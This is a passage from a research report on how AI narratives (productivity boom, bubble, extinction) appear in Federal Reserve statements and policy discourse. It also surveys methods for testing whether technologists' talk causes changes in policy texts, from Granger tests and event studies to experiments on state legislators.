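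Barr also says that predictions about AI range "from the utopian to the apocalyptic", with a footnote to the Dallas Fed article that contains the extinction line. The article reached a Fed governor's speech within eight months, but Barr cites it as an example of how far opinions differ and doesn't take his own view from it. His three paths include neither human extinction nor the end of scarcity, and he had already given a speech in Iceland built on AI scenarios in May 2025, a month before the Dallas Fed published its chart.

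The boom narrative is harder to code in this speech, because a program that skipped the footnotes would record a stronger one than Barr holds. In the main text, he says AI is very likely to have a profound positive effect on productivity growth in the long run, and he cites an estimate that it could add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year over the next decade. In a footnote, he adds that this needn't lift growth far above its long-run trend, because the effects of earlier inventions are fading and the economy may need AI just to keep up its usual pace.

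Other Fed officials discussed the subject in the same months. Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed spoke on AI and monetary policy in February, and Alberto Musalem, head of the St. Louis Fed, spoke about it in May. The BIS map of central bank speeches has no AI topic, so it can't provide a count of such speeches.

The most recent measurement is in *Tracking central bank narratives with LLMs*, published in July 2026 by the investment firm Fulcrum Asset Management. It describes a system in which language models score central bank speeches and link each score to particular sentences. The firm compared three shocks: AI, tariffs and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, an important oil route. Central bankers talked most about AI but drew few conclusions from it for monetary policy. They treated tariffs and the oil shock as negative supply shocks, and the oil shock clearly moved them toward higher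 rates.

Fulcrum calls its text a marketing communication, and the summary doesn't give the counts behind the ranking. AI is also the most discussed of only three shocks, so the ranking doesn't show how it compares with housing or wages. The finding is still believable, because the effects Barr lists push interest rates in opposite directions. An official who believes in all of them could discuss AI at length without reaching an obvious conclusion about rates.

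### Warsh's argument

Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, published *The Federal Reserve's Broken Leadership* in the Wall Street Journal in November 2025, while President Trump was looking for a new chair who would cut rates. The article opens by claiming that "the cost of curiosity is approaching zero" thanks to American innovation. According to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026), Warsh wrote that AI would be a "significant disinflationary force" and would increase productivity. He also argued that the Fed could lower rates by shrinking its huge bond holdings, which had nothing to do with AI.

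He was more emphatic in an interview that December. GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed Pick Faces Skepticism Over AI-Driven Growth* (2026) quotes him calling AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes, past, present, and future". By this report's definitions, this is the boom narrative used to support a policy. The argument is that AI will raise productivity, which will lower inflation and so allow lower interest rates, but each of these steps has its own weakness.

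US productivity growth has been strong, as Warsh has said as Fed chair, but that is weak evidence that AI is causing it and weaker evidence that AI will cause more. Barr points out that the strong period began about five years before his speech, during the pandemic, when a shortage of workers led firms to invest in labor-saving technology and many new businesses opened. Generative AI came later and had spread only modestly. Fed economists Carollo and colleagues likewise found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appeared small so far.

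Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, because firms had to reorganize before they could use them well. Barr cites evidence from manufacturing that productivity falls at first when firms adopt AI and only later rises above its old level. If that holds across the economy, early adoption could lower measured productivity.

**Higher productivity lowers inflation.** The usual reasoning starts from what firms pay for labor per unit of output:

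growth in unit labor costs ≈ growth in wages − growth in productivity

If wages rise by 4 percent and productivity by 1.5 percent, each unit costs 2.5 percent more to make. If productivity growth rises to 2.5 percent and wage growth stays the same, that increase falls to 1.5 percent, and firms can raise prices by less.

But wages usually do respond. In the same December interview, Warsh said productivity gains are "the predecessor to wage gains". If wage growth eventually rises by the same percentage point, the cost per unit grows at 2.5 percent again. AI then lowers inflation only until wages catch up, although workers end up richer.

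Labor costs also don't seem to be the main cause of the inflation the Fed faces now. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September reports that private-sector labor costs per worker grew by 3.3 percent over the year to June. If productivity grew at 2 percent, unit labor costs would have risen by only about 1.3 percent. Consumer prices rose by 3.8 percent in the year to August. Staff attributed the increase in inflation since a year earlier mostly to tariffs, energy and other input costs, and more expensive consumer technology. More output per hour would do little about tariffs or input costs, and AI itself contributed to the higher technology prices.

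Data centers add to demand before they add to supply, because companies need workers, electricity and chips to build them before they can use them. Barr warned that data centers could push up prices where the power grid can't keep up.

The boom narrative can be true and AI still inflationary for years. Suppose companies raise AI investment by 1 percent of GDP and keep it there, while AI adds 0.3 percent a year, the bottom of the range Barr cites, to what the economy can produce. After one year, demand is up by 1 percent and supply by 0.3 percent. Supply catches up in the fourth year, when its gain reaches 1.2 percent. At the top of the range, 0.9 percent a year, it catches up early in the second year. Imports would close the gap sooner, since chips made in Taiwan don't use up American capacity. Any extra spending by the people who build the data centers would make it last longer.

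Belief in the boom can also add to demand. Barr notes that households may save less if they expect higher wages. They would then be spending income that AI hasn't yet produced, and their belief in the boom narrative would push up inflation whether or not it is true.

Even if AI reduced inflation, interest rates might not fall, because AI could also raise the neutral rate (r*), the inflation-adjusted rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. In the rule that Chow and colleagues used, r = ρ + σg, faster growth (g) raises interest rates. Firms also want to borrow more to invest, which pushes rates up. Barr said he had already raised his estimate of r* modestly because of higher productivity.

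The Taylor rule, a standard guide to setting rates that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, makes it possible to compare the two effects. Leaving out the part of the rule that deals with spare capacity, it gives:

change in the policy rate = change in r* + 1.5 × change in inflation

If AI adds 0.9 points to growth and σ is 1, r* also rises by 0.9 points, and AI would have to lower inflation by more than 0.6 points before the rule implied a rate cut. If AI adds only 0.3 points, the threshold is 0.2 points. A bigger boom therefore requires a bigger fall in inflation to justify lower rates. This calculation omits a part of the rule that could help Warsh's case, since the rule also gives a lower rate when the economy can produce more than people want to buy. That would require supply to run ahead of demand, which data center construction puts in doubt.

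Barr concluded that the AI boom "is unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". Musalem thought it "risky to rely on the prospect of higher productivity growth" to solve today's inflation problem. The MarketWatch commentary *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform* (2026) supports Warsh's plans for the Fed but calls his answer to inflation a trap.

### The Greenspan precedent

Supporters of the argument cite the Fed under Alan Greenspan in 1996. Unemployment was low, and several of his colleagues wanted to raise rates before inflation picked up. Greenspan suspected that the official figures understated how much computers had raised productivity, and he persuaded the committee to wait. Unemployment kept falling and inflation stayed low. The episode shows that a central banker can be right about a productivity boom before the statistics confirm it, and that raising rates too early would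 have reduced employment.

Greenspan's decision was safer, however. The Fed's rate was 5.25 percent, roughly three points above inflation, so waiting left policy fairly tight. In August 2026 the rate was 3.5 to 3.75 percent, slightly below inflation of 3.8 percent. Greenspan also declined to raise rates, whereas Warsh originally argued for cutting them. The Fed did raise rates later in the 1990s boom, to 6.5 percent by May 2000, shortly after technology shares began to collapse.

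The 1996 case is also only one success, and people retell it because it worked. A committee that listened to every confident forecast of a productivity boom would have to count the times this failed too.

### What the Fed did

The boom narrative had reached the Fed before Warsh became chair in May 2026. The minutes of the January meeting contained "a dose of AI-optimism" about a coming productivity boom, according to BusinessWorld's *Fed minutes show officials grappling with policy split*. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US rates, has met four times under Warsh.

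| Meeting ending | Target rate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Held at 3.5–3.75% | 12–0 |
| 29 July | Held at 3.5–3.75% | 9–3 |
| 16 September | Raised to 3.75–4% | 12–0 |
| 28 October | Held at 3.75–4% | Two members dissented, for a rise |

The committee's published wording changed at his first meeting, in June. The Federal Reserve's April statement describes solid growth, few new jobs and high inflation, but its account of the economy doesn't mention productivity. The June statement includes the sentence "Productivity growth and capital investment are strong", and the July statement repeats it. The committee rewrote much of the statement in June, so this may be just one of many edits. The sentence also describes the present, so someone who expects nothing special from AI could accept it.

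The minutes of the Fed's June meeting show more worry than hope. *FOMC minutes participants generally saw upside risks to price stability as elevated* (2026), a summary by the financial news service Newsquawk, reports that most participants said growth was outrunning the economy's capacity, partly because of AI investment, and could make inflation more persistent. Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026) describes a committee split between those who saw lasting price pressure from building AI infrastructure and those who expected falling energy prices to lower inflation.

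Warsh left the question of growth open in his August speech at Jackson Hole, the Fed's yearly conference in Wyoming. According to the Washington Examiner's friendly commentary, *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed's artificial speed limit on US growth* (2026), he asked whether AI, investment and productivity are raising the pace at which the country can grow without inflation. Ray Kurzweil complained about a Fed speed limit in his 2001 essay, but economists use the phrase so often that this doesn't prove anyone borrowed it.

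Two weeks after that commentary, the committee voted 12 to 0 to raise rates, with Warsh in favor. Roytburg (2026), in *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike*, reported that it was the first rise in three years and that no cuts were expected through 2027. Irwin (2026), in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*, noted that the increase risked a conflict with Trump, who had long demanded lower rates.

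The staff's review of the economy in the September minutes uses the phrase "AI buildout" four times, to explain higher prices for consumer technology, strong business investment, equipment imports, and foreign factories' output. It never uses the phrase in connection with productivity, and it presents AI mainly as something companies spend money on.

In October the Fed's rate-setting committee held rates. Governor Lisa Cook and Cleveland Fed president Beth Hammack voted against the decision, the first time since 1992 that a governor and a regional president had dissented together (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). Chairman Warsh called productivity growth strong and inflation too high (Warsh, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*). He said high-tech investment was leading an acceleration in capital spending,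 and that these trends "bear watching".

Neither his opening statement nor the June statement mentions "AI" or "artificial intelligence", so a keyword count would find nothing in either, although the chair's best-known argument is about AI. Searching for "productivity" would find both texts, along with decades of central bank documents that have nothing to do with AI.

According to the Fed's October minutes, a few participants who had supported holding rates thought the decision was "a close call" (Rogers, 2026, *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*). Almost all expected further rises if the economy developed as they anticipated, according to International Business Times' *Fed Officials Consider Bigger December Rate Hike* (2026), and two raised the possibility of a half-point rise. In mid-November, futures prices implied a 92 percent chance of a quarter-point rise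 in December and an 8 percent chance of a larger one.

The chair of the most powerful central bank has endorsed the boom narrative, but the bank hasn't adopted the policy that narrative was meant to justify. Warsh may have changed his mind, or he may still expect AI to lower inflation later but see no sign of it yet. He may also have concluded that he lacked the votes. The documents don't show which explanation is right, because with inflation at 3.8 percent, a chair would raise rates whether or not he still expected a boom in 2030.

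The word "boom" also makes these texts harder to code. When Barr says "AI boom", he partly means a surge of investment, which raises inflation, whereas the wave of productivity Warsh talks about lowers it. A program that puts both under one label would show a narrative gaining ground throughout 2026. Separating them suggests that talk of AI inside the Fed shifted from hopes for productivity in January toward worry about spending. This shift is only a hypothesis until someone codes every AI passage in the full minutes, because press summaries pick out what reporters find striking.

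### The bubble narrative

Central banks also repeat the bubble narrative, in which the boom fails because investors have paid more for AI companies and data centers than these will ever earn. When investors find out, the losses spread through the financial system. This narrative suits central banks, many of which have a duty to look for threats to financial stability and report on them regularly. Their officials can repeat it without having to explain why a central bank is discussing it, as they would with the extinction narrative.

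Barr's third path is a version of the bubble narrative. He cites an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years. He compares the risk to the American railroad boom of the late nineteenth century, when railroad bankruptcies weakened banks before the Panic of 1893, and to the fiber-optic cables that telecommunications companies laid around 2000. People kept using the railroads and cables after their owners failed, so the bubble narrative is compatible with the belief that AI will be useful. Barr thinks AI might still become as common as email even if it disappoints.

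Barr also points to a sign in companies' accounting. Companies have usually spread the cost of computer chips over three years, but some now spread the cost of AI chips over five or more. A company that buys $300 billion of chips would record a cost of $100 billion a year over three years, but only $60 billion a year over five. The longer schedule makes its yearly profit look $40 billion higher for the first three years, though it has spent the same amount. If the chips are obsolete after three years, the company still has $120 billion of the cost to record.

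The worry has also reached the Federal Reserve's minutes. ActionForex's *Fed Minutes Signal More Rate Hikes as AI Fuels Inflation* (2026), from a currency-trading site, reports that officials at the October meeting saw risks to financial stability in the rapid growth and opaque financing of AI debt. According to the September minutes, lenders were still demanding relatively high interest on the debt of the largest data center companies. Those minutes also mention market commentary that heavy AI borrowing was helping to push up the government's borrowing costs.

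Earlier, in October 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system, had warned that shares in AI-focused technology companies looked expensive and could fall sharply if investors became less optimistic about AI. In its Financial Stability Report that December, the Bank added that AI companies were relying more on debt, so a fall in share prices could also cause losses for lenders.

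These warnings describe what could happen, and the Bank did not forecast a crash. A coder should record them as a risk that the institution itself asserts, which is a stronger stance than Barr took in a speech he labeled as his own opinion. Financial stability reports exist to list dangers, however, so a warning about AI in one is weaker evidence of how likely officials think a crash is than the same warning in an economic forecast.

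There is evidence on the other side too, some of it from the Fed. At the September meeting, the manager of the Fed's market operations said that the rise in share prices during 2026 came entirely from strong actual and expected profits, and that prices had fallen relative to earnings. In a typical bubble, prices rise faster than earnings. Barr notes in a footnote that most of the big technology companies now investing in AI are hugely profitable, unlike many companies in the dot-com boom.

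But expected profits are themselves a forecast about AI. If a share costs $200 and investors expect the company to earn $10 a share, the price is 20 times expected earnings, which is hardly alarming. If AI brings in only half the expected profit, the company earns $5 a share and the same price is 40 times earnings.

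## Can tech discourse be shown to cause changes in policy texts?

No published study appears to show that what technologists say in public has changed the wording of a bill, a national strategy or a central bank statement. The closest studies measure things that are easier to observe, such as politicians' tweets, clicks on links in emails, and newspaper articles. All of them have to account for common shocks, which are events that change what several groups talk about without one group influencing another.

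### How a lead can appear without influence

Suppose that commentators on AI publish 10 posts a week about human extinction, and ministers, none of whom read the posts, give 2 speeches a week that mention extinction. A company then releases a striking new model. Commentators react the same week, but ministers need two more weeks to have speeches drafted and cleared.

| Week | New model? | Posts | Speeches |
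|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | Yes | 60 | 2 |
| 2 | No | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | No | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | No | 10 | 2 |

If every release has the same effect, the number of speeches always equals one-fifth of the number of posts two weeks earlier. An analyst could then predict the speeches perfectly from the posts, but past speeches would not help predict posts. The ministers would have given the same 12 speeches if every commentator had stayed silent, even though the pattern looks like one-way influence from posts to speeches.

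Adding the release dates to the analysis doesn't show whether the releases or the posts led to the speeches, because the dates and the posts predict the speeches equally well. The analyst needs cases where only one occurred, such as a release that commentators ignored or a burst of posts that no release prompted.

Policy can also influence tech discourse. If a Senate committee announces a hearing three weeks ahead, companies and campaigners will post about its subject in the meantime. Their posts come before the testimony, even though the hearing prompted them.

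Slow publication can also make discourse appear to precede policy when it did not. Suppose a ministry finishes drafting a strategy in March and publishes it in September, and commentators take up the same idea in June. Publication dates would put the commentators first, even though the ministry had already drafted the idea.

Researchers who run many tests will by chance find some cases where one group appears to lead another. Five groups form 20 ordered pairs, and testing each pair for three narratives at four possible delays makes 240 tests. About 12 of these will pass the usual 5 percent threshold even if no group influences any other.

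### How lead-lag tests work

Lead-lag analysis asks whether changes in one series of texts regularly come before changes in another. The standard tool is a test that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. It checks whether one group's past talk improves a forecast of another group's talk. For posts and speeches, the steps are:

1. Count the posts (P) and speeches (S) in each week.
2. Remove any long-term trend, usually by analyzing the change from one week to the next. Otherwise, two series that rise for unrelated reasons will look connected.
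3. Forecast speeches from their own past: S(t) = a + b₁S(t−1) + b₂S(t−2) + error.
4. Add past posts to the forecast: S(t) = a + b₁S(t−1) + b₂S(t−2) + c₁P(t−1) + c₂P(t−2) + error.
5. Test whether the second forecast is better by more than luck would explain.
6. Swap the two series and repeat, to see whether speeches also help to forecast posts.

Step 5 uses a ratio:

F = [(E₁ − E₂) / p] / [E₂ / (n − k)]

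E₁ and E₂ are the sums of the squared errors of the two forecasts, p is the number of terms added, n is the number of weeks and k is the number of coefficients in the longer equation. Suppose three years of data give 154 usable weeks, and adding posts cuts the sum of squared errors from 1,000 to 940. Then F = (60 / 2) / (940 / 149), or about 4.8. This is above the 5 percent threshold of about 3.1, so the analyst would conclude that posts "Granger-cause" speeches.

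The term promises too much. A weather forecast Granger-causes rain, because it comes first and helps to predict it.

A vector autoregression (VAR) extends the method to several groups, with one equation for each group that includes the recent talk of every group. Analysts then simulate a sudden burst of talk from one group and trace how the others respond. Including newspapers in the model helps separate their effect from that of posts. But the model leaves out events such as product launches and scandals unless the analyst adds them.

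### The public and Congress, 2017 to 2019

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, used these methods to test whether the public leads members of Congress on AI. He collected 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI from January 2017 to December 2019. The 612 members of Congress who tweeted in that period wrote about 1.1 million tweets. A keyword search found 1,477 about AI, written by 291 members. Schiff also collected 5,773 *New York Times* articles that contained "artificial intelligence".

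Schiff calls users of the hashtag "the public", but expects them to be younger, better educated and more often male than the population. Many of the accounts probably belonged to AI companies, researchers and enthusiasts. The posts are therefore closer to tech discourse than to public opinion, which makes the study more useful for tracing how technologists' ideas reach officials.

Word lists were used to identify three frames, and a message could have more than one. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of economic growth, the competition frame stresses rivalry with countries such as China, and the ethics frame covers issues such as bias, privacy and safety. In three years, the ethics frame's share of Congress's AI tweets rose from almost none to about half. Its share of the public tweets under the hashtag rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent, so Congress was clearly not just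 copying those tweets on ethics.

Schiff first compared the groups within the same week, using a model that accounts for the momentum in each group's own posting. The table shows how many more tweets Congress wrote about AI in a week when the public's posts were one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation) higher. The p-value is the probability of seeing a connection at least this strong if none existed.

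| Tweets about AI | Extra tweets by Congress | Increase over usual level | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.49 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation frame | 0.46 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics frame | 0.26 | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition frame | 0.03 | 4% | 0.733 |

A VAR with lags of up to two weeks gave similar results. The public's posts accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and Congress had no comparable effect on the public. Schiff concludes that the public led Congress's attention to AI in general and to its economic aspects, but had no special role in drawing attention to its ethical aspects. Schiff's dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), describes the US agenda on AI as still driven mainly by experts.

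The same-week results provide little evidence of who led whom. A rise in the public's posts went with a 22 percent rise in Congress's tweets, while a rise in Congress's tweets went with only a 2.4 percent rise in the public's posts. This gap may come mostly from the size of the counts rather than from one-way influence, and the two p-values are almost identical (0.002 and 0.003). Chance alone makes a count that averages 6.66 a week, as Congress's did, vary by about 39 percent, but it makes the public's count, which averages 31,322, vary by less than 1 percent. The same connection will therefore look much larger as a percentage of Congress's tweets. The evidence on direction has to come from the VAR, whose simulated bursts depend on an assumption about which group moved first within a week.

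The contrast between economics and ethics is also weaker than it sounds. The innovation effect was significant at the 5 percent level and the ethics effect wasn't, but that doesn't mean the two effects differ. Their p-values imply standard errors of about 0.19 tweets for innovation and 0.18 for ethics. If the two estimates are independent, the 0.20-tweet difference between them has a standard error of about 0.26, so the data are consistent with equal public influence on both.

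Schiff warns that the same-week results don't prove causation because they don't account for outside events. Schiff also argues that such events are less likely to explain a strongly one-sided relationship. But as the model release example shows, they can produce one if they reach one group sooner than another.

The study ends three years before ChatGPT's release and has no frame for extinction. It is still good evidence that Congress and people who post about AI tend to discuss AI at the same times, but it can't show whether the posts changed what members of Congress said.

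### Other leads, and a channel nobody can count

Studies of other subjects disagree about whom legislators follow. Schiff cites work by Barberá and co-authors on 100 policy topics, which found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities, though more attentive groups had some influence. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research center at New York University, covers more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021. It found that state legislators' attention responded to their constituents, especially committed partisans, and to members of Congress, but that neither the president nor national media had a substantial effect.

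If this holds for AI, a story told by national media might reach state bills mainly through Congress or local activists. But some communication between legislators is private. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes nine lawmakers from seven states who share advice on AI in a chat founded by New York State Assembly member Alex Bores. Bores said they had noticed lobbyists going from state to state and "sometimes saying different things to different people". A lobbyist's argument that reached the chat could appear in several legislatures within days. In public records, those legislators would seem to have had the idea independently or to have followed whoever spoke first.

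Baird, Benchimol and colleagues (2026), in *The Monetary Policy Statement Database*, collected 6,693 interest rate statements by 51 central banks and tested whether their tone came before changes in the global financial cycle, the tendency of credit, capital flows and asset prices to rise and fall together across countries. Tone helped to predict the cycle one to three quarters ahead, depending on the measure, but the cycle didn't help to predict tone.

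Baird and colleagues took one of their measures from a version of Claude released in 2024, and the data in that comparison run from about 2007 to 2019. The model's training data may have included how the 2008 crisis unfolded, which could make its scores for earlier statements look predictive. But two older measures that only count words also led the cycle at all three delays, so this can't be the whole explanation. A more serious problem is that central banks employ forecasters, so the banks' tone may darken because they can see a downturn coming, even if their words do nothing to cause it. Baird and colleagues accept that they can't rule out omitted common factors.

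### Experiments on legislators

Random assignment rules out common shocks as an explanation for differences between groups, because a new model or a crisis affects every group in an experiment equally. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2024), describes one such experiment on AI. In late 2021, they worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators.

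Each office received one of six versions of an email, chosen at random. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information with fact sheets. The control emails contained only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers also varied whether the emails stressed competition or ethics. They recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on a fact sheet or story, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI that December.

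*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that legislative offices engaged 34 percent more with narrative emails than with control emails, and 28 percent more with emails containing expert information. The researchers conclude that narratives worked as well as expertise. Ethical and economic emails did equally well, regardless of party. Offices engaged more in well-resourced legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy.

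These are relative increases. If 5 percent of control offices had responded (an invented figure), expert information would have raised the share to 6.4 percent and narratives to 6.7 percent. With about 2,400 offices in each group, chance could easily produce that 0.3-point gap. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that either narratives or expert information worked better than the other.

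It does show that the content of the emails caused the extra clicks, but a click requires little commitment. COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* describes five science emails sent to about 3,000 state legislators in 2020; 46 percent of the legislators opened none of them. Legislators who open an email may not read further. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) reports a trial in which economic data led more Democrats to open an email about childhood adversity, but didn't affect how many legislators clicked through to the policy brief.

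*When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021) found that narrative messages could undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. But Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*, on five randomized trials about substance use, suggests that stories may help at least in getting attention.

Changing legislators' positions is harder. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with lobbyists in two state legislatures. In one, a well-connected veterans' advocate briefed randomly chosen legislators on bills about veterans, and a legislative staffer gave other legislators the same information. The advocate had no detectable effect on how many cosponsored the bills. The staffer raised support by about 4 percentage points, after adjusting for the mix of bills.

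In the other three, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators research on education funding and asked them to tweet their support. The research made no detectable difference. In the last experiment, nobody tweeted in either group, so we can't tell whether the email was useless or legislators were never likely to grant the request.

Camp and colleagues also summarize two earlier experiments. In one, a phone call from an interest group's staff didn't win votes for its bill. In the other, lobbyists changed legislators' positions when they took staff to dinner but not when they met them in the capitol.

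These results are consistent if outside messages can win legislators' attention more easily than their support, and if support depends on whether they trust the messenger. Staff and advisers would then matter more than online posts in spreading AI narratives. A researcher who joins a senator's office and repeats what colleagues in the industry say could have more influence than thousands of people saying it online, but only the senator's final text would be public.

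### Event studies

When researchers can't assign messages at random, they can use an event study, which compares what people said just before and just after a message was released. This method assumes that nothing else important changed in that short window.

Bethmage and Zahner, in *Quantifying Economic Narratives*, traced explanations of inflation from the Federal Reserve to the *New York Times* and then to households. They studied 41 Fed press conferences from 2019 to 2023. The Fed schedules nearly all of its press conferences in advance, so their timing rarely depends on that day's news. They used a language model to measure how strongly six narratives featured in each conference, such as that supply chain problems were raising prices, and to identify the same narratives in 15,605 articles.

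Bethmage and Zahner first looked for common shocks. Each extra article telling a narrative in the 24 hours before a conference was associated with a rise of about a third of a point, on a scale from 0 to 1, in how strongly the Fed then told it. A simple lead-lag test would have found the newspaper leading the Fed, but they attribute the pattern to both reacting to the same economy.

They then compared coverage before and after each conference. When the Fed strongly emphasized a narrative, coverage of it rose by about a quarter of an article on average over the next 24 hours. The increase was statistically clear for labor shortages, pent-up demand and the war in Ukraine, but not for supply chains, energy or the pandemic.

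Their opening example is less convincing. On 15 December 2021 the Fed's chair blamed supply bottlenecks for inflation, and within hours the *Times* published an article with the same explanation. The article's web address suggests it was about inflation in Britain, so the Fed may not have influenced it. The average over 41 conferences therefore matters more than any single match.

Finally, Bethmage and Zahner estimated how the coverage affected households' inflation expectations. Coverage and expectations both respond to prices, so they used only the part of the coverage that the Fed's statements predicted. This instrumental-variable method gave a rise of 1.67 percentage points in expected inflation for each extra article.

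The estimated effect is too large to come from one article. The method assumes that press conferences reach households only through the coverage it measures, but people also hear about them on television and from other papers, so the estimate probably includes the influence of those sources. The effect was also concentrated among financially literate graduates, who are the most likely to follow the Fed directly.

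The design would work for AI if researchers could find tech events whose timing was unrelated to politics. Model releases are poor candidates, because legislators can react to the model itself. A public warning from an employee who resigns is a better candidate, because it adds to the discourse without the release of a new model.

### Hawkes models

Event studies need a known starting point. A Hawkes model, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, instead estimates how much each message raises the chance of more messages soon afterward. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and aftershocks. For one group of speakers, the model is:

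λ(t) = μ + Σ αe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of statements at time t, and μ is the background rate of statements that no earlier statement prompted. Each earlier statement, made at time tᵢ, raises the rate by α, and this increase fades at speed β.

On average, each statement directly triggers α/β others. If α is 0.5 and β is 1 a day, every two statements trigger one more, which may trigger others in turn, so a background rate of 2 statements a day leads to 4 a day in total. The ratio is like the reproduction number in Shiller's epidemic model. If it is 1 or more, the expected rate grows without limit.

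To study influence, researchers model how often technologists and officials make statements, using one equation for each group and letting each group's statements raise the other's rate. If one technologist's post triggers 0.002 official statements on average, 5,000 posts trigger about 10. The model uses the exact time of each message, so it can account for the order of messages within a day, which weekly counts don't show.

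A common shock can distort this model's results as well. If a new AI system makes everyone talk more for a week, a model with a constant background rate will count much of the burst as people triggering one another. Researchers can reduce the error by letting the background rate vary with the amount of AI news. The model also needs many precisely timed messages, so it suits tweets and press releases much better than national strategies that appear every few years.

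### How to study the warnings of September 2026

The burst of talk in Congress after Jacob Coxon's extinction warning on 8 September 2026 would make a good event study, but nearby events make the warning's effect harder to isolate. OpenAI released Astra and Sanders proposed a ban five days before the warning, and Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. The cleanest window is therefore 8 to 11 September.

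Researchers would collect every tweet, press release and floor speech by members of Congress from 1 July to 31 October, with the time of each. Coders who don't know the dates would mark whether each one tells the extinction narrative, and whether the speaker asserts, reports or rejects it. Researchers would then make daily counts for three sets of topics:

- extinction or permanent loss of control over AI;
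- other AI topics, such as data centers, jobs and fake sexual images, which Astra's release could also have pushed up;
- topics unrelated to AI, such as tariffs, which would show the effects of the election campaign and the congressional calendar.

Suppose that statements on extinction rise from 2 a day before the warning to 14 a day after it, while statements on other AI topics rise from 40 to 60. If extinction had only kept pace with AI in general, the count would have reached 3:

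excess = 14 − 2 × (60 / 40) = 11 statements a day

The researchers would repeat the calculation as if the warning had come on each of, say, 300 other dates. If an excess of 11 or more turned up for only three of those dates, chance would be an unlikely explanation. They should choose the topics, the window and the main test before counting anything, so that they can't pick the most striking of many results.

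The warning might also have made members talk more about jobs or data centers. The comparison would then understate the warning's effect, and checking against the topics unrelated to AI would help to reveal this.

Another test is to compare members who followed AI researchers on X before September, or whose staff did, as some probably did, with similar members who didn't. If Coxon's post had influence beyond the news coverage, the first group should have reacted sooner. If a member repeated Coxon's wording, or an error from one particular retelling, that would be further evidence that the post or retelling had reached them.

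| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Talk of extinction was already climbing on 3 September | Astra, or Sanders's proposal, started it |
| All AI topics rise by the same proportion on 8 September | AI in general drew more attention |
| Only talk of extinction jumps, within hours of the post | The warning caused the statements |
| Members who followed AI researchers react first | Some of the influence came directly through X |
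| Statements increase but draft bills stay the same | The warning changed talk but not policy texts |
| Drafts gain clauses on losing control, and drafters credit the warning | The warning changed a policy text |

The last two rows require drafts from before and after 8 September, which congressional offices rarely publish. Researchers could ask for the drafts and interview the staff who wrote them. This matters because several of the proposals members promoted that week were already under way.

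Even a clear result would apply only to one unusually dramatic week. To learn how warnings usually affect policy texts, researchers would need to repeat the study for many warnings, including forgotten ones.

### Ranking the designs

The table ranks the designs by how well they can establish that one group's talk caused a change in another's.

| Rank | Design | What it can establish | Main weakness |
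|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomized experiment | A message changed what its recipients did | So far it has measured clicks, tweets and cosponsorship, not the wording of laws |
| 2 | Event study with comparison topics | A particular event changed what people said over the next few days | Another event may fall in the same window |
| 3 | Event study with an instrumental variable | How much influence passed through one channel | It assumes there was no other channel |
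| 4 | Hawkes model | Whose messages usually follow whose, within hours or days | News that excites everyone looks like influence |
| 5 | Granger test or VAR | Whether one group's past talk helps to forecast another's | Common shocks and slow publication can create a false lead |
| 6 | Same-week correlation | Two groups discuss a subject at the same times | It can't show who moved first |

The third and fourth places could be swapped in some studies, because a Hawkes model with good data on the news would be more convincing than an instrument that affects people through several channels.

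Experiments could be extended to policy texts. Advocates already brief the sponsors of state AI bills, so an advocacy group could randomly choose which sponsors hear an extinction narrative along with its policy advice and which hear only the advice. Researchers would then compare how the bills change. With 210 bills, the Future of Privacy Forum's count for 2025, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. If 5 percent of bills would otherwise gain a clause on catastrophic risk, for example, the narrative would have to raise that to about 17 percent. Running the experiment for several years or in more legislatures would make smaller effects detectable.

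## What do the patterns imply about how policy attention to AI risk forms?

No one has yet run the experiments that could show what changes a policy text, but researchers can ask which of four main accounts of how attention forms best fits the record. In the first, Shiller's contagion account, officials pick up a story from people who already tell it.

In his 1984 account of policy windows, the political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments act when people see a problem, someone has a solution ready, and the politics are favorable, all at the same time. A disaster or scandal, known as a focusing event, can briefly open such a window. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in 1993 that a small circle of officials and interest groups usually controls an issue and keeps it out of public view until outsiders get involved and attention rises sharply.

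In the third account, organized carriers such as advocates, companies and friendly experts bring the story to officials. In the fourth, officials respond to evidence of what AI can do and the harm it has caused.

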